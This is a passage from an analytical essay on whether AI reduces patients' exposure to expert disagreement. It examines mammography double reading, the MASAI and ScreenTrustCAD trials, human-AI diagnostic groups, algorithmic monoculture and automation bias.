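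None of these AI experiments told participants how many experts held each view, so the fourth premise has not been tested directly. The results suggest that patients would notice a six-to-three split, and that seeing it would help them most if they could act on it, such as by ordering another stain. A patient with no way to check the diagnosis loses less by not seeing the split, because seeing it might lower their trust without improving their decision.

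## AI as one opinion among human experts

The argument's fifth premise is that AI replaces the occasions on which people would have seen experts disagree. Most patients never get a second opinion, so AI can replace one only where second opinions are common. Breast cancer screening is the best test of this premise, because European programmes get a second opinion on every woman and a large trial has tested AI as a substitute for most of those opinions.

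### Two radiologists for every mammogram

European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, many programmes, including Germany's, require the two to work independently, and some cases then go to a consensus conference or arbitration. In a consensus conference, radiologists look at the images together and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In arbitration, a third radiologist decides.

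The second reading finds many cancers that the first one misses. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* examined 257,671 Danish mammograms taken between 2014 and 2018. The first radiologist caught 63.7% of the cancers, and double reading with arbitration caught 73.9%, so the second reading and arbitration found more than a quarter of the cancers the first radiologist missed. False alarms did not increase, since about 98% of healthy women got the all-clear either way.

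When two radiologists disagree about a woman's images, she usually isn't told, and just gets a letter that clears her or recalls her. The screening programme acts on the disagreement by having someone look at her images again. If AI replaces the second radiologist, she sees no less disagreement than before, but the programme may lose a warning that used to prompt another look.

### What happened when AI chose who got a second reader

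The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported screening worked:

1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
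3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but their instructions were to look at the images themselves before turning on the marks.
4. A radiologist who found a case difficult could send it to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

The table combines their results with the final results, which come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancers* are those that screening failed to find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one.

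| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With 44% fewer readings, the radiologists found 29% more cancers and recalled hardly any more healthy women.

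Interval cancers are the best test of whether dropping the second reader did harm, because they include cancers that the second reader might have caught. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Allowing for chance, the true rate with AI could be from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their standard. An 18% increase would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which matches the counts of 82 with AI and 93 without, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

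The increase in cancers found at screening is harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more of these but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found within two years. Some might have grown until a later screening, when they would have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Both kinds count as successes in the 80.5%. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and about half the rest were high-grade. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

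MASAI shows that a programme can drop the second human reading for about nine women in ten without a large rise in interval cancers, if software chooses the women and marks suspicious areas for the remaining radiologist. The second reading may still have been useful, because the trial tested the sorting and the marks together. The marks may have helped radiologists find enough extra cancers to make up for those a second reader would have caught. Two radiologists who both had the marks might have found even more.

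Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as a separate reader. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also tested AI as a third reader alongside both radiologists, which did better than ordinary double reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the AI's result, and that any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. AI therefore added another source of disagreement, which the programme handled in the same way as disagreement from a radiologist.

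AI can also add a second opinion where there was only one. South Korea's national programme normally uses a single reader. With AI support, the detection rate rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, and recalls did not change significantly.

### Groups of doctors and language models

Adding an opinion helps most when the new judge makes different mistakes from the others. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models meet this condition. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform, for which physicians had submitted 40,762 diagnoses or ranked lists of diagnoses. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most probable diagnoses for the same cases.

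The researchers then formed groups of physicians, groups of models, and mixed groups. Software matched different names for the same disease and scored each diagnosis. A diagnosis counted fully if it was ranked first, half if second, a third if third, and so on, with more weight given to more accurate physicians and models. The diagnosis with the highest total became the group's answer.

Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one physician improved every model, even though four of the five models did better than the average physician. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

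Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to physicians and models making different kinds of mistakes. The models omitted the correct diagnosis from their lists in 34 to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, a single physician named it 30 to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55 to 65% of the time. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were also less likely than two models to rank the same wrong diagnosis first.

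However, physicians' errors were not independent of the models' errors. If they had been, physicians would have named the correct diagnosis in 51% of the cases a model missed, the same rate as across all cases. Their lower rates on the missed cases imply an error correlation of about 0.3, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone. A patient checking a chatbot's diagnosis can therefore expect to learn more from a doctor than from a second chatbot, but the doctor's agreement isn't fully independent confirmation.

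Some features of the study may exaggerate the benefit. Physicians could submit a single diagnosis while the models always gave five, so it was easier for a model to include one that a physician had left out. More than half of the physicians were still in training. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models make fewer mistakes for physicians to correct.

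They suggest that one economical way to use the result is to consult another doctor only when the first disagrees with the models or is unsure. This resembles arbitration in breast screening, with the models as the second reader.

### When every expert consults the same AI

The physicians in that study worked without the models. If they had all consulted the same model first, they would have shared some of its mistakes, and their agreement would have been weaker evidence.

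In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can leave its users worse off even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two employers each hire one applicant from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both can use.

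Suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two equally poor. A human evaluator ranks the excellent applicant first 70% of the time, and an algorithm does so 80% of the time. When either of them doesn't rank her first, she is equally likely to come second or third.

1. If both employers use the algorithm, they hire the top two applicants in a single ranking. One of them gets the excellent applicant unless she comes last, so they succeed 90% of the time.
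2. If both use their own evaluators, the first employer hires her 70% of the time. When the first employer fails, the second employer's evaluator still prefers her to the remaining poor applicant 77.5% of the time. One of them therefore gets her 70% + 30% × 77.5% of the time, or about 93%.

Yet each employer has a better chance of hiring the excellent applicant by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If the rival uses the algorithm, the employer's chance is 45% with it and 43% with a human evaluator. If the rival uses a human evaluator, the employer's chance is 53% with the algorithm and 47% with a human evaluator. Both employers therefore choose the algorithm and have a 45% chance each, although they would have had 47% if both had used people. The second human evaluator was valuable because she could correct the first one's mistake.

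A patient who sees two doctors can lose the benefit of a second opinion if both doctors rely on the same AI. Suppose each doctor is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. When they agree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, they are right 94% of the time, and they disagree on 32% of cases. Now suppose both pass on the answers of an AI that is right 90% of the time. Each doctor is more accurate than before, but they never disagree, and their shared answer is right only 90% of the time.

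Partial reliance on the AI does less damage. If each doctor adopts the AI's answer half the time, at random, and otherwise judges alone, each is right 85% of the time. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, the same as without AI. But two doctors who were each right 85% of the time independently would be right 97% of the time when they agreed. A patient who knows how accurate each doctor is, but not that they use the same AI, will trust their agreement too much.

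There are signs of this outside medicine. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations on large American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three assessed the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended buying 97% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.96, so together they counted as 1.03 independent judges. The correlation is so high largely because models that all recommend buying are right or wrong together. An investor whose three advisers each used one of these models would hear them agree almost every day. Zhang also cites research finding that trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch. This is consistent with investors relying on the same models, though other explanations are possible.

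### Doctors who follow a wrong suggestion

The more readily doctors accept an AI's suggestions, the more their errors resemble the AI's. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

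Correct suggestions helped, which explains part of each gap. But if a panel of the less experienced radiologists had seen the same wrong suggestion, most of them would probably have misclassified the mammogram. The patient would have learned little from their agreement beyond what the AI had suggested.

Training may not prevent this. Sánchez reviewed a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had taken training in AI literacy. In another study, after doctors began using AI routinely during colonoscopies, the share of their unassisted examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI use may explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, AI could make a doctor's separate opinion less valuable as well as less common. Sánchez considers this evidence of harm weaker than the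 evidence that AI improves detection, because the harms were found in single studies or ones with limited designs.

Doctors can also underuse AI. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. So giving a doctor a model does not automatically produce the gains that Zöller and colleagues found. In their study, software combined judgments that doctors and models had made separately, and no doctor had to decide when to defer to a model.

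### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

A hospital can keep a doctor's opinion separate from an AI's by having her record it before she sees the AI's answer. If she writes "benign" and the AI's answer is "cancer", the disagreement stays on record even if she changes her mind. If she sees "cancer" first and agrees, nobody can tell what she would have concluded on her own. Pathologists who saw another doctor's diagnosis first also moved towards it, so the problem is not unique to AI.

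In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities in animals' X-rays, either with the AI's advice visible from the start or after recording a provisional judgment. Those who recorded a judgment first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

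That last finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to use disagreement with the AI as a warning, because radiologists who have already committed to a reading may dismiss the AI's answer. A programme can avoid this by automatically sending every disagreement to a third person, as ScreenTrustCAD did with its consensus conference, instead of letting the first doctor decide whether she needs help.

MASAI mixed the two orders. Radiologists looked at the images before they saw the marks, but they already knew the risk score. A radiologist who knew an examination had scored 2 may have looked less carefully. The trial did not test a version that hid the score, so we don't know whether showing it led radiologists to miss cancers or only saved them time.

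### When a more accurate AI is worth the lost disagreement

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that a patient might gladly give up seeing how experts disagree in exchange for an answer that is right more often.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the patient would have done after seeing the experts disagree. Suppose again that two doctors are each right 80% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time. The patient accepts the doctors' answer if they agree and has a further test if they disagree. The table shows how often the patient gets the right diagnosis. The last row replaces one doctor with the AI and uses the error correlation of 0.3 implied by Zöller and colleagues' data.

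| Who gives the opinions | Test no better than a coin toss | Test right 80% of the time | Test always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doctors, independent errors | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| Two doctors, error correlation of 0.4 | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| AI alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One doctor and the AI | 85% | 91% | 94% |

If no useful test exists, the AI alone is clearly better than two doctors, because knowing that the doctors disagree does not help the patient choose. The AI is also at least as good when the doctors share many errors, even if the test is perfect. The objection fails when the doctors' errors are independent and the test is good. In the first row, the doctors do better than the AI once the test is right more than about 81% of the time.

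The last row suggests a way to keep much of both advantages. If there is no good test, the patient can follow the AI whenever it disagrees with the doctor and still be right 90% of the time. If there is one, the disagreement shows which patients need it. An AI's accuracy is therefore a better reason to consult it than to stop consulting anyone else. The remaining argument for using AI alone is cost, since a doctor's time is expensive and the doctor and the AI would disagree on about one case in five in this example.

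The objection also requires the AI to be more accurate than the experts together, because a panel is usually more accurate than its average member. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, tests this directly by regularly comparing a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question that summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a yes-or-no question, that lead is like the professionals giving the actual outcome a probability of 60.2% when the bots gave it 60%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points, which is like 60% against 49%.

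*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result from another comparison with elite forecasters. At parity, replacing the experts with AI may save a lot of time and money, but there is no gain in accuracy to make up for the lost disagreement. If the bots keep improving, the objection could soon hold for questions like these.

For now, the case for treating AI as one opinion among human experts is weaker for somebody who consults only one bot. The tie was between a small, carefully chosen team of bots and a team of professionals, and each team's forecast combined ten separate ones. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so adding bots did not necessarily help. A user who reads one bot's answer sees neither the chosen team's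 forecast nor how far its members disagreed.
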